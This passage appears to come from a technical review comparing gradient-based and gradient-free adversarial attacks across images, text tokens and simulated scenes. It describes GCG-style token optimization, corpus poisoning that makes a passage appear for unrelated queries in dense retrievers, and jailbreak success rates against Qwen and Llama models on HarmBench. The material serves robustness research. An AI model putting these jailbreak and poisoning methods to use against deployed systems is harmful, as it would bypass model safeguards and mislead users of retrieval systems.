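| Source of the order | CIFAR-10, average queries | ImageNet, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,220 | 54.9 |
| Best surrogate tested | 1,997 | 60.0 |
| The target's own gradient | 1,510 | 86.1 |

All three versions succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. On ImageNet, the surrogate's pixel order gave only about a sixth of the improvement that the target's own gradient gave. Most of this attack's strength comes from the exhaustive test at each pixel.

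Updating the surrogate's ranking during the attack made the attack weaker. Each update sent it back to the top of the list. With an update every 100 pixels, success on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 40.0%, whereas with the target's own gradient it fell only to 97.4%. Revisiting the top-ranked pixels does little harm when the ranking is right, but a surrogate's errors can keep the attack from reaching the necessary pixels.

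### Fair comparisons and realistic surrogates

An attack with a surrogate has an advantage over one without, and published comparisons don't always account for this. The original evaluation of ODS-RGF, which takes its search directions from surrogates, reported that it beat Square Attack, which had no surrogate. In a 2023 survey by Suya and colleagues, ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average, about half as many as Square Attack alone. But the survey's own hybrid needed only 117 with the same surrogates, because it ran Square Attack only on images whose surrogate-made adversarial examples didn't transfer to the target. The hybrid also succeeded on every image, compared with 97.7% for ODS-RGF.

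This suggests testing any method that steers its search with a surrogate's gradient against a baseline that tries direct transfer first and then searches without gradients. The P-RGF experiments don't include this baseline. *GreedyPixel* compares its attack to others that use surrogates, but not to Square Attack, with or without a transfer step.

The surrogates in these studies may also be better than a real attacker could obtain. The survey classifies attacks by how closely the attacker's data resembles the target's training data. It puts all the attacks that use ready-made surrogates to save queries, including P-RGF and *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, in the category where both sets of data come from the same distribution. Suya and colleagues consider an attacker with plenty of loosely related data, such as public photographs, more realistic, but they found no attack designed for that situation.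 They also cite evidence that transfer attacks become much weaker when the two sets of data don't overlap.

An attacker without a suitable surrogate could try to copy the target by training a model on its answers, but that takes queries too. The survey mentions a copying method that uses at least 4 million queries on CIFAR-10 models. In the *Hybrid Batch Attacks* experiments, surrogates saved AutoZOOM about 930 queries per adversarial example on CIFAR-10. Even if the copy worked as well as those surrogates, the attacker would need to generate more than 4,000 adversarial examples to save as many queries as the copying used.

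Real services also tend to return something between full scores and a bare label, such as scores for the few most likely classes. The survey found only one earlier attack designed for this case. The survey also adapted Square Attack to use only the top score. This version beat the earlier attack but mostly did worse than SignFlip, which needs only labels. The extra information should make an attack stronger, so these results probably understate what an attacker could do with partial scores, even without a surrogate.

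## How well do gradients rank word replacements in text?

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up each token's embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and computes everything else from these vectors. The loss has a slope with respect to every number in every embedding, but an attacker can't follow those slopes in small steps as PGD does, because a small step from the embedding of "good" leads to a point that isn't any token's embedding. The attacker has to jump to another token's embedding, much as a sparse pixel attack jumps to another colour.

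An attacker cannot try every possible text. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) gives the example of a 30-token passage with a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens, which allows about 10¹³⁵ passages. Even replacing a single token in a given passage leaves 975,000 options. Gradients can rank these options so that the attacker tests only the most promising ones.

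### Scoring a jump

Text optimizers usually define the loss so that lower is better. Suppose a position holds token t, with embedding eₜ, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. Replacing t with token v moves the embedding by eᵥ − eₜ, so the predicted change in the loss is

⟨g, eᵥ − eₜ⟩

One backward pass gives g for every position. Scoring the whole vocabulary then takes only inner products, with no further passes through the model.

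Some papers derive the score from one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector has a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the embedding table gives the token's embedding, so by the chain rule, the slope for entry v is ⟨g, eᵥ⟩. Replacing token t with token v raises entry v from 0 to 1 and lowers entry t from 1 to 0, which gives the same score as before.

The smoothness bound for pixel changes also applies here, so the prediction is wrong by at most (L/2) · ‖eᵥ − eₜ‖². The following constructed example uses two-dimensional embeddings, g = (−2, 1) and L = 10.

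| Replacement | Move | Predicted change | Largest possible error | True change lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near token | (0.1, −0.1) | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.4 and −0.2 |
| Far token | (1.0, −0.5) | −2.5 | 6.25 | −8.75 and +3.75 |

The score ranks the far token first, although only the near one is certain to lower the loss.

*Oops I Took A Gradient* (Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for sampling, which means drawing random examples from a probability distribution. Its sampler uses gradients to propose changes to discrete variables. Per step, it is roughly at least exp(−LD²/2) times as efficient as a sampler that computes every change exactly, where D is the longest jump allowed. This guarantees 67% of the exact sampler's efficiency for a simple grid of binary variables, but would guarantee only 0.2% with the far token in the example.

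*Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2023) found that one gradient-based sampler accepted almost no proposals on text, because the gradient's predictions were so inaccurate across the embedding space. Sampling is a harder test than optimization, because a sampler needs the predicted changes to be roughly the right size, while an optimizer that tests its candidates only needs them ranked in a useful order.

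Two studies of harmless search tasks suggest that optimizers also perform worse when they replace a token with one far away in the embedding space. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, searched for glitch tokens, which a model fails to repeat when asked. Their method predicts which tokens will make the model most uncertain, but considers only the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token. With larger neighbourhoods, it generally found fewer glitch tokens among the first 1,000 tokens tested. The researchers attribute this to worse predictions over longer distances. However, they also cite evidence that glitch tokens cluster in the embedding space, in which case staying nearby would help even if the predictions were equally accurate at every distance.

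*Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) gives more direct evidence of the problem. The study searched for pairs of tokens with a chosen degree of similarity inside a model. In the earlier layers, picking the tokens with the most negative gradients did not reliably lower the loss. The researchers compared this to taking too large a step, and excluded tokens whose gradients were more extreme than a set limit. Whenever a replacement failed to lower the loss enough, they rejected it and cut the limit to a fifth of its previous value.

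### From HotFlip to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the ranking to attack a classifier that reads news articles one character at a time and sorts them by topic. An article of 200 characters with an alphabet of 96 has 19,000 possible single replacements. Testing them all takes 19,000 forward passes, while HotFlip ranks them with one forward and one backward pass. It combines several changes using beam search, keeping the ten most promising altered texts at each stage and extending each of them.

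HotFlip needed to change an average of 4.2% of the characters to fool the classifier with a confidence of at least 0.5. It was much more successful than an attack that tried random characters when both could change at most 10% of the characters, but the two attacks did not have equal compute.

Whole words were harder to replace without changing the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, among other rules. Under these rules, one or two replacements could fool a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly.

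HotFlip picks changes using the gradient's estimate. AutoPrompt, a later method for improving prompts, instead takes the k highest-ranked tokens for one position and computes the true loss for each. *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) uses a version of AutoPrompt that also accepts a candidate only if it improves on the current text, the same greedy rule that GRS applies to pixels.

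Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends this idea to a batch of candidates across the text. Each step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient at the current text and list the k best-scoring replacements for every position.
2. Draw a batch of candidates at random, each of which replaces one token with another from the list for its position.
3. Run the model on every candidate to get its true loss.
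4. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start again from there.

GCG picks replacements at random from the top of the list, so it doesn't rely too much on the exact order. If the top-ranked token at some position is useless, it is only one of many that the batch might contain.

### The gradient is a small part of the cost

With 512 candidates, a GCG step takes 512 units of compute to evaluate the candidates and three to compute the gradient, so the gradient accounts for 0.6% of the total. Its share is larger when there are fewer candidates.

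| Candidates per step | Units with gradient | Units with random candidates | Gradient's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 35 | 32 | 8.6 |
| 150 | 153 | 150 | 2.0 |
| 512 | 515 | 512 | 0.6 |

Text is a good place to test whether gradients are informative, because replacing the gradient's list with random tokens in GCG saves almost no compute. A comparison at equal steps is therefore close to one at equal compute, unlike the comparison between GRS and Sparse-RS. With a batch as large as GCG's, a gradient that takes less compute, such as the predicted one in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, can also save very little.

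### How often is the ranking right?

Few published studies compare predicted and true changes for text. Su and colleagues did so for dense retrievers, which embed queries and passages as vectors and return the passages closest to the query. They wanted to write a passage that the system would return for many unrelated queries. The gradient identified the best replacement token 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, random guessing would achieve about 0.003% and 0.03%. The gradient therefore ranked tokens far better than chance, but an attack that always used its first choice would usually miss the best one.

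Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, tested the ranking on a different task: searching for short texts that strongly activate a chosen feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activations that responds to a pattern in the text, such as mentions of magnets. For 50 features, they went back to the texts GCG had passed through and, at each one, drew 64 new candidates from the gradient's top 1,024 tokens.

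The candidates that raised the activation were spread almost evenly over those 1,024 ranks, so a token near the top was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom. But the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top ranks. A method that keeps only the best of a batch benefits from a few very good candidates, even if most of the others are no better than average.

The even spread also covers only a small part of the ranking. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so all 1,024 were in the top 0.4%. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, more of the improvements came from higher-ranked tokens. The gradient can apparently separate promising tokens from poor ones, but can't order the most promising ones very well.

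Gradient ranking may also underrate some kinds of token. Cardoso and colleagues drew another 64 candidates from the model's own token predictions. Many of the improvements among these had very good gradient ranks, but many others had very bad ones, and the badly ranked tokens were mostly punctuation and formatting. However, the plot shows only the number of improvements in each range of ranks, not the number of candidates. Models often predict punctuation, so some of the badly ranked improvements may only reflect how many punctuation tokens were among the candidates.

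If the gradient does underrate punctuation, the search could miss useful replacements. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, used GCG to find prompts that have the same effect as ordinary, harmless ones. When they removed one token at a time, the token whose removal changed the model's behaviour most was often a punctuation mark. The prompts also contained rarer tokens than the originals. Melamed and colleagues suggest that rare tokens, which the model has seen little in training, give the optimizer a stronger signal. But most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, so a search with random candidates might favour them too. The study doesn't include such a search for comparison.

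### Gradients against random candidates

Su and colleagues also compared gradient-ranked candidates with random ones. At each step, one attack tested the 150 tokens that the gradient ranked highest for a random position, and the other tested 150 random tokens. Each attack kept its best candidate if it improved the loss, and ran for 2,000 steps. The first attack is a version of HotFlip that also checks the true loss, and calculating gradients added only 2% to its compute.

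The third attack, AGGD (approximate greedy gradient descent), tests 150 candidates, the top five for each of the passage's 30 positions. If none of them helps, it moves on to ranks six to ten, and so on, whereas HotFlip may draw the same position again and repeat the same tests. The table shows the percentage of test queries from a dataset of Google searches for which the passage appeared in the top 20 results, averaged over four runs.

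| Retriever | Random candidates | HotFlip | AGGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 80.2 | 91.1 | 92.5 |
| Contriever-MS | 32.5 | 58.4 | 63.5 |
| ANCE | 31.0 | 65.7 | 80.9 |
| DPR-mul | 3.7 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| DPR-nq | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The best evidence that gradients are worth computing for text is HotFlip's advantage over random search. HotFlip beat random candidates on all five retrievers, and again on a second dataset. In one test, random search needed 900 candidates per step to match HotFlip with 30, which Su and colleagues call a 30-fold difference in speed. The difference is about 27-fold (900 against 33) if the gradient is counted as three extra candidates.

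AGGD's lead over HotFlip was large only on ANCE. On the other four retrievers in the table, it was no larger than the typical variation between runs. The researchers also compared the candidates that the three methods chose from the same passage. The best one was in AGGD's set more than 85% of the time and in HotFlip's less than 13% of the time. This is partly because HotFlip draws its candidates from only one position in 30. AGGD takes five tokens from each position and chooses among them by the true loss, so it doesn't use the gradient to choose between positions either. The experiments don't include GCG, which already spreads its candidates over many positions, so AGGD might have a smaller advantage over it.

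Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) found much less benefit from gradients in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*. They generated ten images from each of 100 prompts and tried to recover a suitable prompt from each image. The optimizers maximised the similarity between the prompt and the image according to CLIP, a model that embeds text and images in the same space. GCG and random search each tested 512 single-token replacements per step for 3,000 steps, which comes to 1.545 million units for GCG and 1.536 million for random search.

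Both methods found prompts nearly as good as their best within about 25 steps, then improved very slowly. Their final prompts were about equally similar to the originals, and so were the images made from them. Williams and colleagues ask why the gradient makes so little difference. They base this question mainly on the similarity of the final prompts and images, which the optimizers weren't directly maximising. The objective was CLIP similarity, and GCG was among the best optimizers in the study on that measure, so its gradients may have helped.

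Batch size may explain why random search kept up at first. If 1% of all replacements improve the text, a random batch of 512 has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one improvement, so a better ranking can only make the best candidate somewhat better. If only 0.01% of replacements help, that chance falls to 5%, and a gradient that made helpful candidates ten times as common in the batch would raise it to 40%. Gradients should therefore matter more later in the run, when helpful replacements are rarer, but both methods slowed down together.

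One possible reason is that few helpful single replacements were left. CLIP's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, so a 20-token prompt has just under a million single replacements, and random search tested 1.5 million candidates. Once no single replacement helps, even a perfect ranking can't help GCG. In the retrieval experiments, random search tested only 300,000 candidates, with roughly 900,000 replacements available at any point. But a shortage of helpful replacements can't explain everything, because the attacks on ANCE also levelled off, yet HotFlip still finished 35 points ahead of random search.

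Results from PEZ, another optimizer in the image study, suggest that the gradients did contain useful information. PEZ keeps a continuous version of the prompt, computes the gradient at the nearest real tokens, and applies the step to the continuous version, so many small steps can add up before a token changes. PEZ doesn't test batches of candidates, so its 3,000 steps took about 9,000 units of compute, less than 1% of what GCG used. It improved more slowly per step, but its prompts produced images closer to the originals than the prompts from GCG or random search did.

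The evidence on both sides is limited. The retrieval result comes from one research group and one kind of model, and the image result depends on CLIP. *May I have your Attention?* found no significant advantage for gradients over unguided greedy search on language models, which gives some support to the sceptical side.

### Adding search to GCG

GCG can also fail because of a poor starting text or a bad choice during the search. Cardoso and colleagues ran it several times from the same starting text on 50 features, most of them difficult. The gap between the best and worst runs was typically 20% of the feature's highest activation on ordinary text. Starting from text the model had generated gave better results than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases.

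ADAPT, their hybrid method, therefore begins with a gradient-free beam search. It builds up texts by adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps the texts that activate the feature most. It then improves ten or more texts in parallel, in three separate groups so that one early success doesn't crowd out the rest. Each iteration is equally likely to use GCG's gradient-guided replacements or replacements drawn from the model's predictions.

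The main experiment covered 486 features from six layers of the model. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of them. It beat BEAST, a gradient-free beam search that adds tokens only at the end, on 84.0%. GCG beat BEAST on 56.4%. GCG was stronger in the early layers and BEAST slightly stronger in the last ones. The two methods often failed on different features, which is a good reason to combine them.

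The methods did not have equal compute limits. By the published settings, GCG improved six texts over 50 iterations and tested 32 candidates per text in each iteration, or 9,600 candidates per feature. ADAPT tested at least 8,000 in its main phase, after a beam search that began with 5,000 single tokens, so it probably used more compute than GCG. Testing more candidates does not guarantee better results, since BEAST tested about 41,000 and did worse than both.

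ADAPT's better results than GCG's are evidence for adding gradient-free search to a gradient method. They don't show how much the gradients contribute to ADAPT, because Cardoso and colleagues did not report results for a version that keeps the beam search and the separate groups but draws every replacement from the model's predictions. With 32 candidates per text, dropping the gradient would save less than 9% of the compute in a gradient-guided iteration, so even a small benefit could justify keeping it.

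## When do gradient steps cost more than they return?

Some attacks manipulate a simulated scene instead of editing pixels or words directly. The attacker might steer a car or rotate a three-dimensional model of a bus. A simulator computes how objects move, and a renderer turns the scene into the image the target model sees. To get a gradient for the car's steering or the bus's angle, the attacker has to backpropagate through these programs as well as the target model. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) lists Brax, MuJoCo and NVIDIA's Newton among the simulators that compute derivatives on GPUs. But getting these gradients takes extra computation and engineering, and they can be very noisy or wrong on average.

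### Slopes that multiply over time

A simulator applies the same update again and again, so by the chain rule the effect of an early change on a late state is a product with one factor per step:

∂sₜ/∂s₀ = (∂sₜ/∂sₜ₋₁) · … · (∂s₂/∂s₁) · (∂s₁/∂s₀)

Here sₜ is the state after t steps. With a single variable, each factor is a number. After 80 steps, the product is about 2 million if every factor is 1.2, and about 0.00000002 if every factor is 0.8.

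In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) found that the variance of the gradient for a simulated walking robot grew exponentially with the number of steps, even though the loss looked smooth when averaged over random runs. Averaging more gradients reduces the error only slowly, because halving the typical error takes four times as many samples.

A loss can have steep slopes even when its values stay within narrow bounds. For example, Metz and colleagues add the ripple 0.1 · sin(xw/π) to a shallow bowl. The ripple never changes the loss by more than 0.1, but its steepest slope is 0.1w/π, or about 32 when w is 1,000. A zeroth-order estimate uses only loss values, so its noise doesn't grow with w. In their test, gradients from the backward pass were less noisy than this estimate when w was small and noisier when w was large. The zeroth-order estimate still gets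 worse as the number of variables rises, and images have many variables.

### A collision that every sampled gradient misses

One way to smooth a rugged loss is to add random noise to the variables and average the resulting losses. A first-order estimate of the smoothed loss's slope averages the gradients at the noisy points, while a zeroth-order estimate uses only the loss values there. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) uses a step function to show how the first-order estimate can fail.

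Suppose a ball scores 1 if it clears a wall and 0 if it hits it. Let θ be the throwing speed above the minimum needed, and add normally distributed noise w with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is the probability that θ + w is at least zero. At θ = 0, its slope is the height of the normal curve at its centre:

1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40

Throwing harder can raise the score from 0 to 1, but the score is flat on both sides of that jump, so the gradient is zero at every sampled point and averaging more samples doesn't change that. The zeroth-order estimate instead multiplies each score by its noise value and averages the products. With noise values of −1.2, −0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the estimate is (0.4 + 0.9)/4 ≈ 0.33. With enough samples, it approaches 0.40.

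Occlusion causes the same problem in a renderer. When the edge of a bus moves past a pixel, the pixel's colour jumps from background to bus. Before or after the jump, a small movement may not change the colour.

Programmers can replace the jump with a steep ramp, but this doesn't solve the problem in practice. If the ramp is 0.001 wide, its slope is 1,000, and each sample has about a 0.04% chance of landing on it. The first-order estimate is now right on average, but there is a 67% chance that 1,000 samples all miss the ramp. Every gradient is then zero, and so is their measured variance, which makes the estimate look reliable even though it is wrong. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias.

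### Mixing the two estimates

A weighted average can combine the first-order estimate g₁ with the zeroth-order estimate g₀:

g = α · g₁ + (1 − α) · g₀

The usual weight depends on the two variances, v₁ and v₀:

α = v₀ / (v₀ + v₁)

If v₀ is 4 and v₁ is 1, α is 0.8. In the ball example v₁ is zero, so α is 1 and the mixture relies entirely on the wrong estimate. Suh and colleagues therefore add a condition:

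ε + α · B ≤ γ

B is the distance between the two estimates, ε is the uncertainty in the zeroth-order one, and γ is the largest error the user will accept. With B = 2, ε = 0.4 and γ = 1, the weight α on the first-order estimate can be at most 0.3. If ε alone exceeds γ, the method uses only the zeroth-order estimate.

These tests used control tasks rather than attacks, but an attacker working through a simulator faces the same kinds of loss. When one block pushed another through a soft spring, first-order gradients did better than zeroth-order estimates, but the zeroth-order estimates did better when the spring was 100 times as stiff. In a tennis task with 21 parameters and 200 time steps, the first-order method still missed many balls, while the zeroth-order method and a mixture of the two both learned to return them. The mixture needed only slightly fewer iterations than the zeroth-order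 method, and that lead might disappear after counting the extra computation for its gradients.

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated the experiments. They confirmed the empirical bias but found that γ needs heavy tuning, with suitable values ranging from 0.005 to 100 million across tasks. Their alternative compares the spread of the loss values with that of the gradients. If the loss varies a lot between samples while the gradients hardly vary, the samples have probably missed a jump, and the method switches to the zeroth-order estimate. In the ball example, the variance is 0.25 for the scores and zero for the gradients, so the test would catch the problem. One setting worked on all the tasks from the original study.

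On three standard robot-control tasks, however, checking for jumps with the condition on γ did no better than weighting by variance alone, even after tuning and with much stiffer contacts on two of the tasks. The best method calculated a separate variance weight for each time step and each action. So noise seems to be a more common problem than jumps in such tasks, although jumps can still ruin a particular one.

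### Steering traffic into a collision

An attacker can also leave the troublesome parts of a simulation out of the gradient. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) does this to find traffic situations in which a self-driving system crashes. The attack controls the steering and acceleration of one, two or four background cars over 80 time steps, a total of 160 to 640 variables. It tries to bring the nearest background car close to the self-driving car, and penalizes background cars for leaving the road or hitting each other.

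A background car's steering affects its distance from the self-driving car in two ways. It changes where the background car goes, and it changes what the self-driving car sees and therefore how it reacts. KING computes the gradient only through the first effect, using a simple model of vehicle motion. It still simulates the self-driving car's reaction in full at every iteration, so leaving the second effect out of the gradient affects the direction of the next step but not the test of whether a crash occurs.

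The comparison covered 80 routes at each traffic density and allowed every method 180 seconds per route on one graphics processor. The table gives the percentage of routes on which each method found a valid collision.

| Method | 1 car | 2 cars | 4 cars | Overall | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 62.5 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 66.7 | 1.38 |
| SimBA (greedy random search) | 60.0 | 71.3 | 61.3 | 64.2 | 1.38 |
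| CMA-ES | 67.5 | 75.0 | 62.5 | 68.3 | 1.40 |
| Bandits (estimated gradients) | 37.5 | 30.0 | 21.3 | 29.6 | 4.43 |
| Gradients through both paths | 78.8 | 72.5 | 76.3 | 75.8 | 3.27 |
| KING | 86.3 | 82.5 | 78.8 | 82.5 | 1.90 |

KING's lead of 14 points over CMA-ES is good evidence for gradients, because the budget was equal in time and not just in iterations. A KING iteration took only 36% longer than a CMA-ES iteration, since running the simulation takes most of the time. KING's advantage was smaller on easy routes. With one background car, random search took 9.3 seconds on average to find collisions on half the routes, and KING took 10.0. With four cars, KING took 6.4 seconds and CMA-ES took 9.4.

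The complete gradient did worse than the partial one, and with two cars it did worse than CMA-ES. Hanselmann and colleagues attribute this to computation time, since 180 seconds allow about 55 iterations with the complete gradient and 95 with the partial one. Noise from the second path could also have contributed, and comparing the two gradients at equal iterations would help separate the two explanations. Hanselmann and colleagues expect the second path to matter more against a driving system that is harder to fool.

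KING also avoids the kind of jump seen in the ball example. It minimizes the distance between the cars, which changes smoothly as they approach each other, and it stops the simulation when they collide, so no gradient has to pass through the impact.

Because KING ignores the second path, it works with cameras and other sensors that have no usable gradient. It caused crashes in about 80% of scenarios against a second driving system, TransFuser, whose images came from the ordinary CARLA driving simulator. That test did not compare KING with a gradient-free attack.

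### Turning a bus in front of a camera

Gradients did much worse in *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018), where the attack chooses an object's position and rotation in three dimensions. The study used 30 detailed models of objects such as school buses and traffic lights. For most objects, the Inception-v3 classifier correctly classified only about 3% of random poses, so an attacker who will accept any mistake hardly needs to search.

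Alcorn and colleagues therefore tried the harder task of making the classifier output one particular wrong class. They tested 50 target classes per object, with 50 runs for each. Every run began with 300 random poses and then took 100 further steps.

| Method | Median success (%) | Renders in the 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78 | 100 |
| Slopes from finite differences | 92 | 1,800 |
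| Slopes from a differentiable renderer | 32 | 100, each with a backward pass |

The last column follows from the published method. Finite differences need two renders per variable, and the study represented each of the three angles by its sine and cosine, bringing the total to nine variables and 18 renders per step. Finite differences therefore used far more renders than random search for the same number of steps. If random draws succeeded independently, giving random search as many renders would have raised its success rate from 78% to more than 99%. That overstates the likely gain, because each run narrowed its search according to its first 300 poses, and some runs may have narrowed it badly. The targets also favoured random search, since they were the 50 wrong classes it had found most often for each object.

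The differentiable renderer's result is also hard to interpret. Its lighting and image quality differed slightly from the ordinary renderer's, and Alcorn and colleagues say the figures are not directly comparable. But they mention preliminary tests, whose data they did not publish, in which finite differences beat the renderer's own gradients on the differentiable renderer. If the result holds, the problem was the gradients themselves. This renderer replaces the jumps at edges with an artificial slope, which allows gradients to be computed but may not predict what happens when the object turns.

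The ordinary renderer was also several orders of magnitude faster. Because it is so fast and a pose has so few variables, gradient-free search is the natural first choice for poses, as it is for rotations of flat images.

### Newer attacks change the surface

Several recent attacks keep the object's shape and change its texture. This suits gradients better, because a texture has thousands of colour values and changing them doesn't move any edges. Even so, *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) found that two earlier attacks of this kind did worse than random textures on some object detectors.

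*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) identifies two likely causes of weak gradient-based camouflage attacks. At some distances, the renderer samples only scattered points of the texture, so the points between them receive no gradient. Gradients from different viewpoints can also conflict, because a colour change that hides a car from the front may expose it from the side. The paper spreads gradients to neighbouring points, removes the overlap between gradients from different viewpoints, and reports stronger attacks as a result.

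In tests with *ALLUDE* (2026), a system for evaluating such attacks, success fell as the camera covered a wider range of angles and distances. An attack tuned to a single view may therefore look much stronger than it would against a moving camera.

### Memory and engineering

The backward pass needs intermediate values from the forward pass, so the computer must store or recompute them. If each of 80 simulation steps produces 100 megabytes of these values, storing them all takes 8 gigabytes. The attacker could instead save only the simulator's state at every ninth step and rerun nine steps at a time during the backward pass, which takes about 0.9 gigabytes plus the saved states. Rerunning the steps adds roughly one forward pass, so a gradient step takes four forward-pass units instead of three. Gradient-free search doesn't need this storage and can often test more candidates in parallel on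 the same hardware, an advantage that forward-pass units don't measure.

Making a program differentiable also takes work. *UNDREAM* (2025) notes that differentiable renderers lack simulation features and complex weather and often need specialist set-up, so many researchers prefer ordinary simulators. *UNDREAM* connects the two. *Beyond the Patch* (2026), which attacks robots that act on camera images, makes only part of the scene differentiable. It renders the attacked object with a differentiable renderer and everything else with the standard simulator, then combines the two images.

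Another option is to fit a differentiable model of a real scene. *VIPA* (2026) attacks image classifiers by projecting a pattern onto objects. Before the attack, it fits a model of the projector, scene and camera over 20,000 iterations. This makes sense for an attacker who will try many patterns in the same place, but for a single pattern it could easily take longer than searching directly.

### Counting passes under a common budget

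Once a pipeline is differentiable, a comparison still has to count the passes each attack makes. Cinà and colleagues enforce AttackBench's limit of 2,000 passes by wrapping the target model in code that counts them. When an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper stops it and returns the best adversarial example found so far, so the attack's own code doesn't have to change.

AttackBench then plots robust accuracy against the permitted size of the change. It compares the area under this curve with the area under a curve made from the best result any attack achieved on each image. Suppose a model classifies 90% of unchanged images correctly and the best results reduce its accuracy to zero at a size of 10. An attack that never succeeds has an area of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the best results have an area of 3 and the attack being scored has an area of 4, its optimality is (9 − 4)/(9 − 3), or 83%.

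The table shows four CIFAR-10 results, with passes converted into forward-pass units. The scores are comparable only within each pair, because σ-zero and VFGA minimize the number of changed values, while EAD minimizes the total amount of change.

| Attack and code library | Forward passes | Backward passes | Forward-pass units | Optimality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero, original code | 999 | 999 | 2,997 | 98.4 |
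| VFGA, AdvLib | 388 | 18 | 424 | 80.2 |
| EAD, Foolbox | 923 | 923 | 2,769 | 70 |
| EAD, ART | 334 | 1,665 | 3,664 | 53.3 |

Both versions of EAD stayed within the same limit, but the ART version used a third more computation and produced a weaker attack. VFGA used a seventh as much computation as σ-zero, partly because it stops early. On ImageNet, however, it succeeded on 63.6% of images, compared with 100% for σ-zero.

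Default settings made an even larger difference. When the limit was on the total length of the change, APGD scored 36.2% on ImageNet with its original code and 95.9% with AdvLib's. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original code used cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib used Croce and Hein's scale-free loss. A gradient attack with the wrong loss can waste most of its budget. AttackBench doesn't yet include gradient-free attacks, so it can't show when one of them would have done better with the same budget.

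### Predicting the gradient

If the backward pass is too slow, an attacker can try to predict the input gradient instead of computing it. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* fits a linear formula that predicts the gradient from values inside the model partway through the forward pass. The attack can then skip the rest of the forward pass and the entire backward pass.

The paper tested this on language models, where an attack succeeds if the model answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. GCG replaces tokens, while FGSM and PGD change the embeddings directly, which an attacker who can only type text can't do. The table shows results on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

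| Attack and model | Success, exact (%) | Success, predicted (%) | Successes per second, exact | Successes per second, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, Qwen3-4B | 12.6 | 6.8 | 0.65 | 4.11 |
| FGSM, Llama-2-7B | 18.6 | 15.4 | 1.37 | 7.28 |
| PGD, 10 steps, Qwen3-4B | 35.6 | 3.9 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| PGD, 10 steps, Llama-2-7B | 49.3 | 15.4 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| GCG, Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4 | 50.9 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
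| GCG, Llama-2-7B | 17.2 | 19.4 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

On Qwen3-4B, FGSM processed 12 times as many prompts per second with predicted gradients as with actual gradients, and produced about six times as many successful attacks per second. Predicted gradients are therefore useful when someone needs many adversarial examples, such as for training a model. They are a poor choice for measuring robustness because the attack succeeded on barely half as many prompts with them.

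Taking ten steps instead of one nearly tripled the attack's success rate on Qwen3-4B with exact gradients, but lowered it from 6.8% to 3.9% with predicted gradients. The paper suggests that errors build up because the attack predicts each new gradient at a point it reached by following earlier, inaccurate predictions.

Fitting the formula also takes time, and a new model or a different kind of prompt may require a new fit. If fitting takes T seconds, and an attack takes a seconds per prompt with exact gradients and b seconds with predicted ones, the fit pays for itself after

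T / (a − b)

prompts. In one test on Qwen2.5-3B, fitting took 159 to 260 seconds, and the break-even point was between 1,280 and 2,113 prompts. This calculation counts prompts attempted, so it ignores any loss of success.

GCG lost no measurable accuracy, because it still chooses among its candidates by the true loss. Suppose 10% of candidates are helpful with an exact gradient and only 5% with a predicted one. A batch of 64 then contains at least one helpful candidate 99.9% of the time with the exact gradient and 96.2% with the predicted one, so the predicted gradient leaves only about one more step in 27 without a helpful candidate. The difference matters more when helpful candidates are rare. If the shares are 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances are 6.2% and 3.1%, and the attack needs about twice as many steps to make the same progress.

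The predicted gradient made GCG 1.5 to 3 times as fast, which is surprising because GCG normally spends almost all its computation on evaluating candidates. If running time were proportional to computation, a speed-up of 1.5 would require a batch of no more than about six candidates. With larger batches, the backward pass must have taken a far larger share of the time than of the computation, perhaps because graphics processors evaluate many candidates in parallel.

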